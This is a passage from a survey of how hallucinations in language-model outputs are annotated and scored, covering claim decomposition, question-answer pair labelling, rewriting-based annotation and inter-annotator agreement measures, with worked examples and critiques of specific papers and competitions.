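Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured this effect on biographies of 500 people by each of 12 models. They split the same texts with seven methods, which produced averages of 20 to 43.5 claims per biography. GPT-4 ranked first with all six methods that used a language model to split the text, scoring between 51% and 56%. With the seventh, which used a grammatical parser, it scored 35.6% and ranked third. The parser produced some very odd claims, such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights, so the range of about five points across the other six is a fairer estimate of how much the choice of a sensible method matters.

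Language models now seem to split texts into claims accurately. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), a manual check of 410 claims found only one that misrepresented the response, though 13 others made no sense without their context. *VetScore* (2026) found problems in 11 of 120 splits of veterinary answers, and correcting them barely changed the scores. However, accurate splits of the same text can still give different scores, as the three splits of the forecast do.

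Splitting can also remove context that affects whether a claim is true. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a claim that, according to a Facebook post, 11 photos date from the 1918 flu pandemic. FActScore's method split this into two claims that put less emphasis on the post as the source. The original claim could still be true if the photos are from another year, because it is about what the post says.

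*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) addressed several of these problems. The method extracts only claims that someone could check, so it skips advice, opinions and fiction. It uses the surrounding sentences to replace words like "he" with names, and it keeps details such as time and place within the claim. A language model then compares each claim with Google search results. SAFE, an earlier method that also uses Google, had split one sentence into claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Three raters compared the two methods' lists of claims and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements, but they had been told to favour lists with little unverifiable content, which VeriScore was designed to produce.

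VeriScore also takes account of length, because a model can get a perfect FActScore by making only a few safe claims. If a response has *C* claims, of which *S* are supported, then

*P* = *S*/*C*, *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1), score = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

where *K* is the median number of claims in all the models' responses to that kind of prompt. Suppose *K* is 20. A response with 8 supported claims out of 10 has *P* = 0.8 and *R* = 0.4, and scores 0.53. A response with 20 supported claims out of 30 scores 0.8, although it has ten unsupported claims and the first has only two. A VeriScore is therefore not an error rate.

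VeriScore's "unsupported" label is also broad, because it covers both contradicted claims and claims with inconclusive evidence. When annotators compared 320 claims with search results, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Researchers still use the method, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) made it the main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

A longer claim is easier to check but can fail because of one detail. VeriScore treats "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" as a single claim, so a wrong year reduces its score to zero. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) counts the population, the year and the exclusion as three units, so with the same error the sentence would score two out of three. Its verifier also records which part is wrong. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores correlated with human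 scores at 0.89 to 0.91, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for VeriScore, so partial credit made little difference there.

### One question for each relation

Annotators could instead describe each error in their own words, as Peisakhovsky and colleagues propose. This makes it clear what is wrong, but someone then has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same error. Annotators can also miss errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues started from a dataset that already had written explanations, and found errors in 128 of the 500 summaries labeled error-free.

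*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026) presents QASemConsistency, a method in which annotators check each part of a text separately. The method splits a sentence into predicates, such as "bought" or "death", and their arguments, such as who bought something, what they bought and when. Each relation between a predicate and one argument becomes a question-answer pair. For example, "Mary bought a book yesterday" gives three pairs: "Who bought something? Mary", "What did someone buy? A book" and "When did someone buy something? Yesterday".

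The annotation has four steps:

1. A parser, with help from a language model for sentences like "John is a musician", writes the pairs for the generated text.
2. Annotators check whether the source mentions or implies each answer. If it doesn't, every pair with that answer counts as unsupported.
3. For the remaining pairs, annotators judge whether the source supports the whole relation.
4. A majority vote of three annotators decides each label, and the share of supported pairs gives an overall score.

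One source reports the death of a man who had measles. An examination could not establish whether measles was the main cause, and an inquest was due to open on Tuesday. The summary states that the man died of measles, that the inquest has opened, and that the examination failed to establish how he got the illness.

| Question and answer | Supported? |
| --- | --- |
| Who died? A man | Yes |
| How someone died? From measles | No |
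| What did someone get? Measles | Yes |
| What has been opened? An inquest | No |
| What didn't something establish? How he got the illness | No |

In this example, the words "how he got the illness" correctly imply that the man had measles but misstate what the examination was meant to find out, and a mark on that span can't record both.

The summary scores 7 out of 12 with these pairs and 1 out of 5 with FActScore-style claims. Cattan and colleagues attribute the difference to claims that mix supported and unsupported information. That is true, but the extra pairs include easy ones such as "Who was examined?", and 7 out of 12 seems too high for a summary that gets most of its news wrong.

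The dataset has 3,098 pairs from news summaries, biographies and answers by search engines that use language models. Annotators agreed with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72 on the summaries, about 0.78 on the biographies and 0.67 on the search answers. The summaries came from CLIFF, an earlier dataset whose annotators had marked individual words with a kappa of 0.35. Agreement probably improved partly because everyone judged the same list of pairs, whereas people who mark words also have to find the errors and decide where they begin and end.

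A comparison of the two sets of labels gives better evidence for the method. Of the 74 summaries, 10 had no marked errors in CLIFF but had at least one unsupported pair, and seven of these did contain errors. According to one, the US had suspended talks "to broker" a ceasefire in Syria, but the source described talks to sustain one. People also judged which of two summaries was more consistent with the source. Their judgements correlated at 0.73 with the pair scores and at 0.11 with scores based on marked words, though this test used only 37 pairs of summaries.

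Automatic detectors did reasonably well on the same task. Cattan and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on supported pairs and its accuracy on unsupported pairs, so guessing scores about 50%. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 76% on the summaries, 82% on the biographies and 79% on the search answers. Turning the pairs into ordinary statements lowered the accuracy of a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, by 3 to 6 points, perhaps because the questions make it clearer which relation to check.

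The main drawback is the labeling effort. About 150 texts produced over 3,000 pairs, and three people had to label each pair, although the second step saved them some of the work. The parser also makes mistakes, with an F1 score of 76% on verbs and 72% on nouns that describe events, and nobody checks the relations it misses.

### Correcting the answer

Annotators can also correct the text itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, had 40 people correct 150 answers that language models had written in Chinese, while a word processor recorded every change. Each person corrected 15 answers, using either Google or GPT-4o to check facts, and four people worked on each answer. The researchers told them to keep the original structure and style where possible, then treated every deleted token as a hallucination.

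The answers already had span labels for comparison because they came from Mu-SHROOM, the competition that Vazquez, Mickus and colleagues describe in *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025). The researchers tested four hypotheses.

| Expected | Found |
| --- | --- |
| People using GPT-4o would work faster, delete more and add more than people using Google | No significant differences |
| People with a computer science background would work faster, delete more and add more | They deleted significantly less (3,246 tokens each, compared with 4,068), with no significant difference in time or additions |
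| Answers to open-ended questions would have more deletions, more additions and lower agreement | Only the additions differed significantly |
| Rewriting would identify more hallucinations than span marking, with higher agreement | Both confirmed |

The second result may reflect subject knowledge, since most of the other participants had studied humanities and many questions were about history or art. The fourth hypothesis also predicted more added information, but this can't be compared with span marking, which adds no text.

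The reported agreement was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for span marking. For each token, the measure is the share of pairs of people who treated it the same way, including pairs who both left it alone. If one person marks only "dry" in the Monday forecast and another marks only "strong winds", they share no marked words, but their agreement is 70% because neither marked the other seven words.

Liu, Chen and colleagues describe the measure as a binary version of Fleiss' kappa, but it lacks kappa's correction for chance. If everyone deleted half the tokens at random, they would agree on 50% of them, and if everyone deleted 80% at random, they would agree on 68%. Correcting for chance would lower 0.756 to about 0.51 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. The figure for span marking is strangely low, because people who each marked the same share of tokens at random would agree on at least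 half of them. Perhaps some annotators marked nearly everything and others hardly anything.

The number of tokens marked per answer is a useful check because it leaves out the tokens that nobody marked.

| Share of annotators who had to mark a token | Span marking | Rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

Of the tokens that at least half of the people deleted when rewriting, 58% were deleted by all of them. The corresponding figure for span marking is 15%. Unanimity is more likely with four people than with the six who marked some of the Mu-SHROOM answers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. For example, if each person had an independent 80% chance of marking a wrong token, all four would mark it 41% of the time and all six 26%.

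Agreement was probably higher with rewriting, but rewriting may not be the reason. The two groups consisted of different people, and the original annotators could use only Wikipedia to check facts. A fairer test would have comparable groups mark or rewrite the same answers with the same tools.

The larger number of deletions doesn't mean that people found more errors, either. One answer named the wrong film as David Sandberg's first and added that it had won the Palme d'Or. A participant replaced the title and deleted the whole sentence about the prize, which was no longer relevant. The replaced and deleted tokens all count as hallucinations, although the film the answer named may have won the prize.

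Deletions can also reflect a preference about wording. Someone who rewrites the forecast as "Expect rain on Monday, with a high of 12" has deleted several correct words. In the experiment, some participants changed the Chinese spelling of the director Andrei Konchalovsky's name because it differed from the spelling in the question, while others left it alone. The record of changes doesn't show whether those who changed it thought the name was wrong or just preferred the other spelling. Participants could label each change as a correction of fact or of wording, but this would take longer, and they could disagree about the labels too.

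## How agreement between annotators is calculated

When several people mark the errors in a text, researchers usually report how closely the marks agree. Many formulas measure this agreement, and their scores for the same two sets of marks can range from 0 to 1.

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, check "Monday will be dry at 12 degrees with strong winds" against the weather data. Ana marks "dry" and "strong winds", while Ben marks "will be dry" and "with strong winds". They seem to have found the same two errors, but Ben starts his spans earlier. The table sorts the sentence's ten words by who marked them.

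| | Ben marked | Ben did not mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana marked | 3 (dry, strong, winds) | 0 |
| Ana did not mark | 3 (will, be, with) | 4 (Monday, at, 12, degrees) |

### Measures based on shared words

Raw agreement is the share of words that both annotators treated the same way:

raw agreement = (marked by both + marked by neither) ÷ all words = (3 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.70

Intersection over union (IoU) leaves out the words that nobody marked:

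IoU = marked by both ÷ marked by either = 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50

The F1 score comes from the evaluation of detectors, where one set of marks is the prediction and the other is the reference. Precision (*P*) is the share of predicted words that are in the reference, and recall (*R*) is the share of reference words that are in the prediction. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

If we treat Ana's marks as the prediction and Ben's as the reference, precision (*P*) is 3/3 and recall (*R*) is 3/6, so F1 is 0.67. Swapping their roles swaps precision and recall but doesn't change F1.

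For a single text, F1 equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU). An F1 of 0.67 and an IoU of 0.50 therefore represent the same level of agreement, although the F1 score looks better.

All these scores also depend on the unit counted. Ana marked 15 characters, counting the spaces inside spans, and Ben marked 28, including all of Ana's. Their IoU in characters is 15/28, or 0.54. It rises because they agreed more closely about the wind, and "strong winds" is much longer than "dry".

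IoU can be extended to more than two annotators in at least two ways. The strict version divides the amount of text that all annotators marked by the amount that at least one marked. Another version takes each character that at least one annotator marked, calculates the share of annotators who marked it, and averages these shares. Calculated on words, the second version gives Ana and Ben 0.75 instead of 0.50. It also gives 0.50 to two annotators who marked entirely different words, because half of the annotators marked each of those words. Papers may use "IoU" for either version, so readers need to check which one a paper uses.

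### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement includes words on which the annotators agree only by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *P*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

Ana marked 30% of the words and Ben 60%. If they had marked words at random at these rates, both would mark a given word with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and neither would mark it with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. *P*ₑ is therefore 0.46, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.46) ÷ 0.54 = 0.44.

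Fleiss' kappa works for any number of annotators. Its observed agreement is the share of pairs of annotators who agree on a word, averaged over all the words. It calculates chance agreement, *P*ₑ, from a single marking rate pooled across all annotators. Ana and Ben marked a word in 9 of their 20 decisions, so the pooled rate is 0.45. *P*ₑ is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505, and kappa is 0.39.

Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead of agreement:

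α = 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ

The observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, is 0.30. The expected disagreement, *D*ₑ, is the probability of getting one mark and one non-mark when drawing two of the 20 decisions at random without replacement. This is 2 × 9 × 11 ÷ (20 × 19) = 0.52, which gives an alpha of 0.42.

| Measure | What it treats as chance | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator marks words at random, at their own rate | 0.44 |
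| Fleiss' kappa | All annotators mark words at random, at one pooled rate | 0.39 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | The decisions actually made fall on the words in random order | 0.42 |

Cohen's kappa is the highest of the three because its estimate of chance agreement allows for Ben marking twice as many words as Ana. The other two measures count that difference as part of the disagreement. Alpha and Fleiss' kappa are nearly the same on long texts, but alpha can handle missing annotations and give some disagreements less weight than others. For example, a researcher could give "minor" against "major" less weight than "no error" against "major".

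IoU and F1 do not correct for chance agreement. This matters little when errors are rare, but two annotators who each marked 90% of the words at random would have an IoU of about 0.82.

### Why kappa needs fixed units

Calculating kappa requires a list of items that every annotator has judged. Annotators can all judge the same claims or question-answer pairs, but they decide for themselves how many spans to mark and where each one begins and ends. Kasner and colleagues therefore rule out basic measures such as Cohen's kappa for comparing spans.

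Researchers can avoid this problem by treating each word as an item, as in the calculation above, but kappa then depends on the chosen unit and the amount of correct text as well as on how well the annotators agree. With characters instead of words, Ana and Ben's kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.50. If the forecast continues with ten correct words that neither of them marks, their word-level kappa rises to 0.58, and with ninety such words it rises to 0.65, although they still disagree about the same three words. As the correct text gets longer, kappa approaches their F1 score of 0.67.

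Treating each possible span as an item doesn't help either. A ten-word sentence contains 55 spans of one or more consecutive words. Ana and Ben each marked two, with none in common, but they agree on the 51 that neither marked, so their raw agreement would be 93%.

One solution is to leave out the spans that nobody marked. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in its supplementary results for a competition to detect errors in models' descriptions of images. Its "span accuracy" is IoU with whole spans as the items. It divides the number of correct spans by the total number of correct, wrong and missed spans, because the set of spans that a detector could have correctly left unmarked is not clearly defined.

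Word-level kappa also misrepresents how people annotate. When Ben marks "with strong winds", he makes one decision about one claim, but kappa counts three independent decisions. It calculates chance agreement as if annotators scattered marks over single words, which no real annotator does.

### Comparing whole spans

Other measures compare whole spans and differ in what counts as a match. The strictest, exact-span F1, counts two spans as a match only if they have the same beginning and end, so Ana and Ben score 0.

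CH-Wang and colleagues gave partial credit for overlapping spans. They considered exact matching too strict because their annotators often disagreed about boundaries, and they didn't want to count words because long spans would then weigh more than short ones. Precision is the average share of each predicted span that falls inside some reference span, and recall is the average share of each reference span that falls inside some predicted span. All of Ana's spans lie inside Ben's, so her precision is 1. She covers one third of "will be dry" and two thirds of "with strong winds", so her recall is 0.5 and her F1 score is 0.67. This equals the word F1 only because Ben's two spans have the same number of words.

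A third option is to set a minimum IoU. *HalluScope* (2026), which deals with models that process images as well as text, pairs each predicted span with at most one reference span and counts the pair as a match if its IoU is at least 0.5. The two wind spans match, with an IoU of 0.67, but the two "dry" spans don't, because their IoU is only 0.33. One match out of two spans on each side gives an F1 of 0.50.

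Belikova and Rykov propose a measure based on containment, which they call Span Coverage F1. Its two parts are:

*P* = predicted spans that lie entirely inside a reference span ÷ all predicted spans

*R* = reference spans that contain at least one predicted span ÷ all reference spans

The score is again 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*). It is meant for annotations that mark roughly where an error is, so that other boundaries could also be correct. A detector gets full credit for picking out a narrower phrase within the marked region, but no credit for a span that extends beyond it.

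| Measure | Ana's marks as the prediction | Ben's marks as the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact-span F1 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 with an IoU threshold of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Partial-credit F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 1 | 0 |

The measure in the last row is awkward for agreement between people, because neither Ana nor Ben is the reference. It makes more sense for scoring a detector against reference annotations.

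None of these scores takes the error category into account. Kasner and colleagues calculate both a "soft" partial-credit F1, which ignores categories, and a "hard" one, which only counts overlaps where the categories match. If Ana and Ben both called the wind "not checkable" but Ana called "dry" contradictory and Ben called it misleading, their soft F1 would be 0.67 and their hard F1 would be 0.40. The gap between the two shows how much of the disagreement is about categories.

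Kasner and colleagues also correlate the number of spans that different annotators marked in each text. This is only a rough check for people who skip texts or mark far too much, because two annotators could mark the same number of spans in every text without ever choosing the same words.

### Gamma: aligning the spans before comparing them

Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier introduced the gamma measure in 2015 for tasks in which annotators choose both the spans and their categories. It matches one annotator's spans to another's, then measures how much they differ.

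1. Give every possible pair of spans a dissimilarity, based on their positions and categories.
2. Find the alignment with the lowest total dissimilarity. A span can stay unpaired, at a fixed cost.
3. Divide that total by the average number of spans per annotator. The result is the observed disorder.
4. Generate random annotations that resemble the real ones, align them in the same way, and average their disorder.

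Gamma is then

γ = 1 − observed disorder ÷ expected disorder

A common formula for the difference in position is

*d* = ((|*s*₁ − *s*₂| + |*e*₁ − *e*₂|) ÷ (*l*₁ + *l*₂))²

where *s* and *e* are the start and end of each span and *l* is its length. "Dry" starts two words later than "will be dry" and ends at the same point, and the lengths add up to four words, so *d* is (2/4)² = 0.25. For the wind spans, *d* is (1/5)² = 0.04. If the categories match, the observed disorder is 0.29 ÷ 2 = 0.145. The expected disorder has to come from a simulation. If it were 0.8, gamma would be 0.82.

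Gamma is 1 when the annotations align perfectly and 0 when agreement is no better than chance, and it has no lower limit. The random annotations that represent chance consist of whole spans, so they mark plausible stretches of text in the wrong places. This is more realistic than marking single words at random.

Gamma can also pair marks that are close together but don't overlap. If Ana objects to the temperature by marking "12" and Ben does so by marking "degrees", their IoU and F1 are 0 because they share no words, but gamma can still pair the adjacent marks. However, the score is hard to check by hand. It depends on the simulation, the penalty for leaving a span unpaired and the weight of categories relative to positions, so two studies are comparable only if they used the same settings.

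### The same marks under six measures

Belikova and Rykov tested how much the choice of measure matters. They used 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM, which keeps each annotator's marks separate. These answers had 1,665 sets of marks, or about 11 per answer.

The first comparison covered 6,280 pairs of annotators who had both marked something in the same answer but hadn't marked exactly the same text. In 1,403 of these pairs (22.3%), one annotator's marks lay inside the other's and both had the same number of separate marks, even though the instructions asked everyone to mark as few characters as possible.

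The figure only roughly shows how often annotators agree about an error but differ about its boundaries. It leaves out pairs where one annotator marked an additional error. It would include a pair where Ana marked only "dry" and Ben marked the whole sentence as one span, although Ben might be objecting to the temperature too.

Belikova and Rykov treated each annotator in turn as a detector and scored their marks against two references built from the other annotators' marks. The majority reference contains the characters that more than half of the others marked, and the union contains every character that any of them marked. Two of the six measures, DetEval-1D and CLEval-1D, are adapted from tests of programs that find text in images. DetEval-1D normally requires a prediction to cover at least 80% of the reference span, with at least 40% of the prediction inside it. CLEval-1D counts the characters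 covered and deducts a little when one span corresponds to several.

| Measure | Majority reference | Union reference | Nested marks only, union reference | One character per reference span |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact-span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.503 | 0.031 |
| DetEval-1D | 0.574 | 0.239 | 0.281 | 0.014 |
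| CLEval-1D | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.605 | 0.057 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first two columns give scores for the same human marks. Span Coverage F1 gives the second-lowest score of the six measures against the majority reference and the highest against the union. The union is wider, so an annotator's marks are more likely to fit inside it, but they are less likely to match its boundaries or cover most of it. Each answer has around ten other annotators, and a single one who marks generously can make the union much wider.

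The method of averaging also affects the scores. The table shows averages of separate scores, where the wider reference lowers character IoU from 0.561 to 0.462. When Belikova and Rykov instead pooled the counts before calculating the score, character IoU was almost the same with either reference, at 0.455 and 0.461. Pooling gives more weight to cases with a lot of marked text.

The third column covers the 376 cases in which the annotator's marks lay strictly inside the union and had the same number of separate spans. Span Coverage F1 is 1 by definition in such cases, so its perfect score is no evidence that it is a better measure. The other scores in the column show how heavily each measure penalises an annotator who marked a narrower part of the same region.

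The last column shows the weakness of containment, which is that very small marks can earn a full score. Belikova and Rykov tested a prediction that marked just one character inside each reference span. It covered 3.1% of the reference text on average, yet its Span Coverage F1 was perfect. In the forecast example, someone could mark only the "d" of "dry" and the "s" of "strong" and score 1 against Ben. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 with character F1 or IoU. Together, the scores show whether the marks fall in the right places and how much of the reference they cover.

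### Texts with no marked errors

If Ana and Ben both mark nothing in a correct forecast, they agree completely, but most of the formulas give no score. IoU, F1 and kappa all become 0 ÷ 0, in kappa's case because the expected agreement is 1. If only Ben marks something, IoU, F1 and Cohen's kappa are all 0, whether he marks one word or half the sentence.

Gamma is undefined if either annotator marked nothing, so Kasner and colleagues had to skip these texts when calculating it. To make up for this, they introduced a separate score for texts where at least one set of marks is empty:

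*S*∅ = 1 ÷ (1 + number of spans the other annotator marked)

When one annotator marked nothing, the score is 1 if the other also marked nothing, 1/2 if the other marked one span, and 1/3 if the other marked two. It counts spans and ignores their length, so marking a whole paragraph as one error lowers the score less than marking two separate words. The score distinguishes one doubtful mark from ten, whereas IoU is 0 in both cases.

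The alternative is to give such texts a fixed score and include them in the average. SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition organised by Vázquez and colleagues, did this. Detectors had to mark errors in English, French, Italian and Chinese answers to questions about images. For IoU, a character counted as wrong if any annotator had marked it. The competition also calculated a rank correlation between the share of annotators who marked each character and the probability that the detector gave it, which takes account of disagreement between annotators instead of reducing their marks to a single verdict. Another version of the correlation took the type of error into account.

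The results show that an empty prediction or reference gets 1.0 for IoU and the labelled correlation only if the other is empty too. The written rule is that items with "empty predictions or references get 1.0", which, taken literally, would give a perfect score to a program that never marked anything. The organisers' baseline marked nothing, and its IoU in English was 0.155, the share of English test answers without any marked errors. In Chinese, both figures were about 0.255. Kulakov, Solikhov and Bondarenko (2026), who entered a detector, point out in *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* that the baseline had identical scores on all three measures. That is what one would expect if its only credit came from answers without errors.

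A fixed credit for correctly marking nothing is reasonable, since a good detector should leave a correct text unmarked. But the average score then depends on how many correct texts the test contains. In Chinese, the baseline, which marks nothing, had an IoU of 0.480 on a random sample of model answers but only 0.048 on answers that people had written with deliberate errors. The best detector scores on the two sets were almost the same, at 0.579 and 0.575. On the random sample, the best detector was therefore only 0.10 ahead of the baseline, which the detector scores alone would not show.

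A working detector can score lower than one that marks nothing. When Kulakov and colleagues paired each answer in the Chinese development set with the wrong image, their detector marked errors in almost all the answers and had an IoU of 0.225, compared with 0.355 for marking nothing.

The rule also favors marking nothing when it is uncertain whether a text contains an error. Marking a single character in a correct text lowers the score from 1 to 0, while marking an error imperfectly earns only part of a point. Suppose a detector's marks have an average IoU of 0.5 on texts that contain errors. If a text has probability *q* of being correct, marking nothing scores *q* on average, and marking something scores 0.5 × (1 − *q*). Marking nothing therefore has the higher average score whenever *q* is above one third, even if the text probably contains an error.

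Depending on the language, 31% to 46% of the detectors' outputs in the competition contained no marks, compared with 15% to 26% of the human annotations. The scoring rule may be part of the reason, but a detector that misses errors would produce the same pattern. Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't show directly whether a detector was right to mark nothing, and suggest a separate measure for this.

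An experiment by Kulakov and colleagues shows why it is useful to score answers with and without errors separately. They compared two versions of their detector, one of which received each answer twice so that it could use the end of an answer when judging the beginning. On 157 English answers they had set aside, the repetition raised the overall IoU only from 0.376 to 0.385, which is within the variation they had seen between runs of a simpler version. On the answers that contained errors, it raised the IoU from 0.235 to 0.294. The version with the repeated answer must therefore have wrongly marked more of the correct answers, so the two changes largely cancelled out in the overall score.

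## How far annotators agree, and why they disagree

If one annotator marks "dry" in the Monday forecast and another doesn't, one of them has probably made a mistake. Some researchers treat nearly all disagreement as error and try to remove it with clearer guidelines, more training and a final round of corrections. Others think some texts have no single correct annotation, and that a dataset with one verdict per text discards useful information.

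The basketball reports fit the first view, because Thomson and Reiter found that annotators who left an error unmarked had usually just missed it. A competition described in *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for the second view. Five crowd workers judged each of 4,000 English outputs from programs that translated sentences, paraphrased them or defined words. They answered yes or no to whether a reference text supported all the information in the output, and they split on 29% to 32% of the items, depending on the part of the dataset. One disagreement was about whether a "cigarette" can contain anything smokable or only tobacco.

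To check for carelessness, Mickus and colleagues reviewed 200 annotations. Half came from the five fastest workers, who had each judged 20 items in under three and a half minutes. They considered all 200 sound, meaning they could reconstruct some reasoning behind each answer. This is a generous test, since one can usually think of a reason for a yes or a no. The researchers also caution that five annotators per item is few, and that a larger group might have leaned more clearly one way.

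Carelessness could have caused that many splits only if it was severe. If every item had a clear answer and each worker independently got 10% of them wrong, about 8% of the items would split three against two. For 30% to split this way, each worker would have to be wrong about 22% of the time.

### Mu-SHROOM

Much the same group ran Mu-SHROOM the following year, this time labelling spans instead of giving yes-or-no judgments. Vazquez and colleagues chose Wikipedia pages, wrote questions that the pages could answer, and collected answers in 14 languages from 38 language models, typically two or three models per language. They then picked fluent, relevant answers that seemed to contain hallucinations, though a few turned out to contain none, so the dataset is useful for studying where people locate errors but not for estimating how often the models make them. At least three people marked each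 answer.

Agreement on the test answers ranged from 0.49 in English to 0.87 in Italian. The measure, which Vazquez and colleagues call IoU, is the lenient version, which averages the share of annotators who marked each character over all characters that at least one of them marked. With *n* annotators it can't fall below 1/*n*, so annotators whose marks don't overlap at all still score 0.50 if there are two of them and 0.08 if there are twelve.

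The score therefore tends to fall as annotators are added, even if the new ones are just as careful. In English it was 0.76 with two annotators and 0.55 with six. One can remove the minimum by calculating

adjusted score = (score − 1/*n*) ÷ (1 − 1/*n*)

For two annotators, this is ordinary IoU, and for a larger group it is the average share of the other annotators who also marked a character that one annotator marked. The last two rows of the table assume about 11 annotators for each English test answer and three for each Italian one.

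| | Annotators | Reported score | Lowest possible | Adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 2 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| English | 6 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| English, test answers | 11 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Italian, test answers | 3 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.81 |

Most of the fall within English disappears after the adjustment. The rest may arise because each extra annotator can add characters that nobody else marked. But the gap between English and Italian hardly changes, so the number of annotators doesn't explain it. The two languages also had different annotators, models and answers, any of which could be responsible, so the gap doesn't show that errors are easier to see in Italian.

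Vazquez and colleagues rechecked 100 randomly sampled outputs per language and tabulated the results for nine languages. At this sample size, the percentage for a single language has a margin of error of up to about ten points. Vazquez and colleagues regard the differences over where spans begin and end as genuine disagreement, which is closer to the second view.

### Keeping the disagreement in soft labels

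Mu-SHROOM records the disagreement in soft labels, which give the share of annotators who marked each stretch of text. If five people check the forecast, and all mark "dry", four mark "strong winds" and two include "with", the soft labels are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4. A majority vote would treat "dry" and "strong winds" as certain errors and "with" as certainly correct. With soft labels, researchers can test whether a detector is less confident about "with" than about "dry".

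With only three annotators, a soft label can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so one person's mistake changes it by a third. Soft labels also don't show why annotators disagreed. With an even number of annotators, a label of 0.5 could mean that half of them overlooked an obvious error, or that all of them considered the words and half thought they were acceptable. A detector should be confident in the first case and uncertain in the second. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), by a Central China Normal University team that entered the competition, calls for a scheme that handles disagreement better and accounts for the severity of errors.

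### What the annotators were asked to do

Agreement can be much higher when annotators have less to decide. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes two datasets of answers to Arabic questions. For the first, two annotators compared whole answers with verified answers and supporting evidence. Cohen's kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of the 17 models that wrote the answers. The questions had already been filtered for clarity, which probably removed many items that annotators would have disagreed on.

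Some items leave little room for disagreement. One question in the second dataset asks for the name of the tenth day of the month of Dhu al-Hijja. The verified answer is the Day of Sacrifice, but the model answered the Day of Arafa. Anyone who compares the two answers can see that they conflict.

*HalluVerse25* made the task easier in another way. GPT-4 inserted errors into factual sentences, and annotators saw the original next to the edited version, so they didn't have to find the error or look anything up. They only had to say whether the edit had changed an entity, changed a relation or added an unsupported statement, or whether it was ungrammatical or harmless. Kappa was 0.75 for English, 0.72 for Arabic and 0.81 for Turkish. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used the same approach for answers and dialogue summaries in *Halluverse-M3*, with kappas from 0.74 for Hindi to 0.83 for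 English.

People who have to find the errors themselves tend to agree less. When CH-Wang and colleagues compared their three annotators on whether a response contained any hallucination, Fleiss' kappa was 0.39 for news summaries, 0.50 for dialogue and 0.55 for restaurant descriptions. The researchers measured agreement after the pilot and the revision of the guidelines, but before they merged the marks. The order seems natural, since a news article takes much longer to check than a short list of a restaurant's attributes.

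For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha on the worst label each annotator used in a summary. Alpha was 0.75 for "consistent" against "unwanted", 0.68 when they counted benign hallucinations as consistent, and 0.58 when they added "questionable" as a third class. The last drop is unsurprising, since "questionable" is the label for spans that people classify differently. The researchers had also deliberately picked difficult passages.

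In *RAGTruth* (2024), a dataset of responses written from supplied passages, pairs of annotators had a raw agreement of 91.8% on responses and 78.8% on spans.

| Source | What annotators did | Measure | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alansari and colleagues | Checked whole answers against verified ones | Cohen's kappa | 0.94–0.98 |
| Abdaljalil and colleagues | Named the type of a planted error | Cohen's kappa | 0.74–0.83 |
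| *HalluVerse25* | Named the type of a planted error | Cohen's kappa | 0.72–0.81 |
| Bao and colleagues | Marked and labelled spans, compared by summary | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.58–0.75 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Marked spans, compared by response | Fleiss' kappa | 0.39–0.55 |
| Vazquez and colleagues | Marked characters | Lenient IoU | 0.49–0.87 |
| *RAGTruth* | Marked and labelled spans | Raw agreement | 91.8% by response, 78.8% by span |

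This table doesn't rank the datasets, because only some of the rows use comparable measures. The last two don't correct for chance. RAGTruth's 91.8% agreement would be a kappa of 0.84 if both annotators found errors in half of the responses, but only 0.54 if both found errors in a tenth of them. Even the kappas describe different decisions about different texts.

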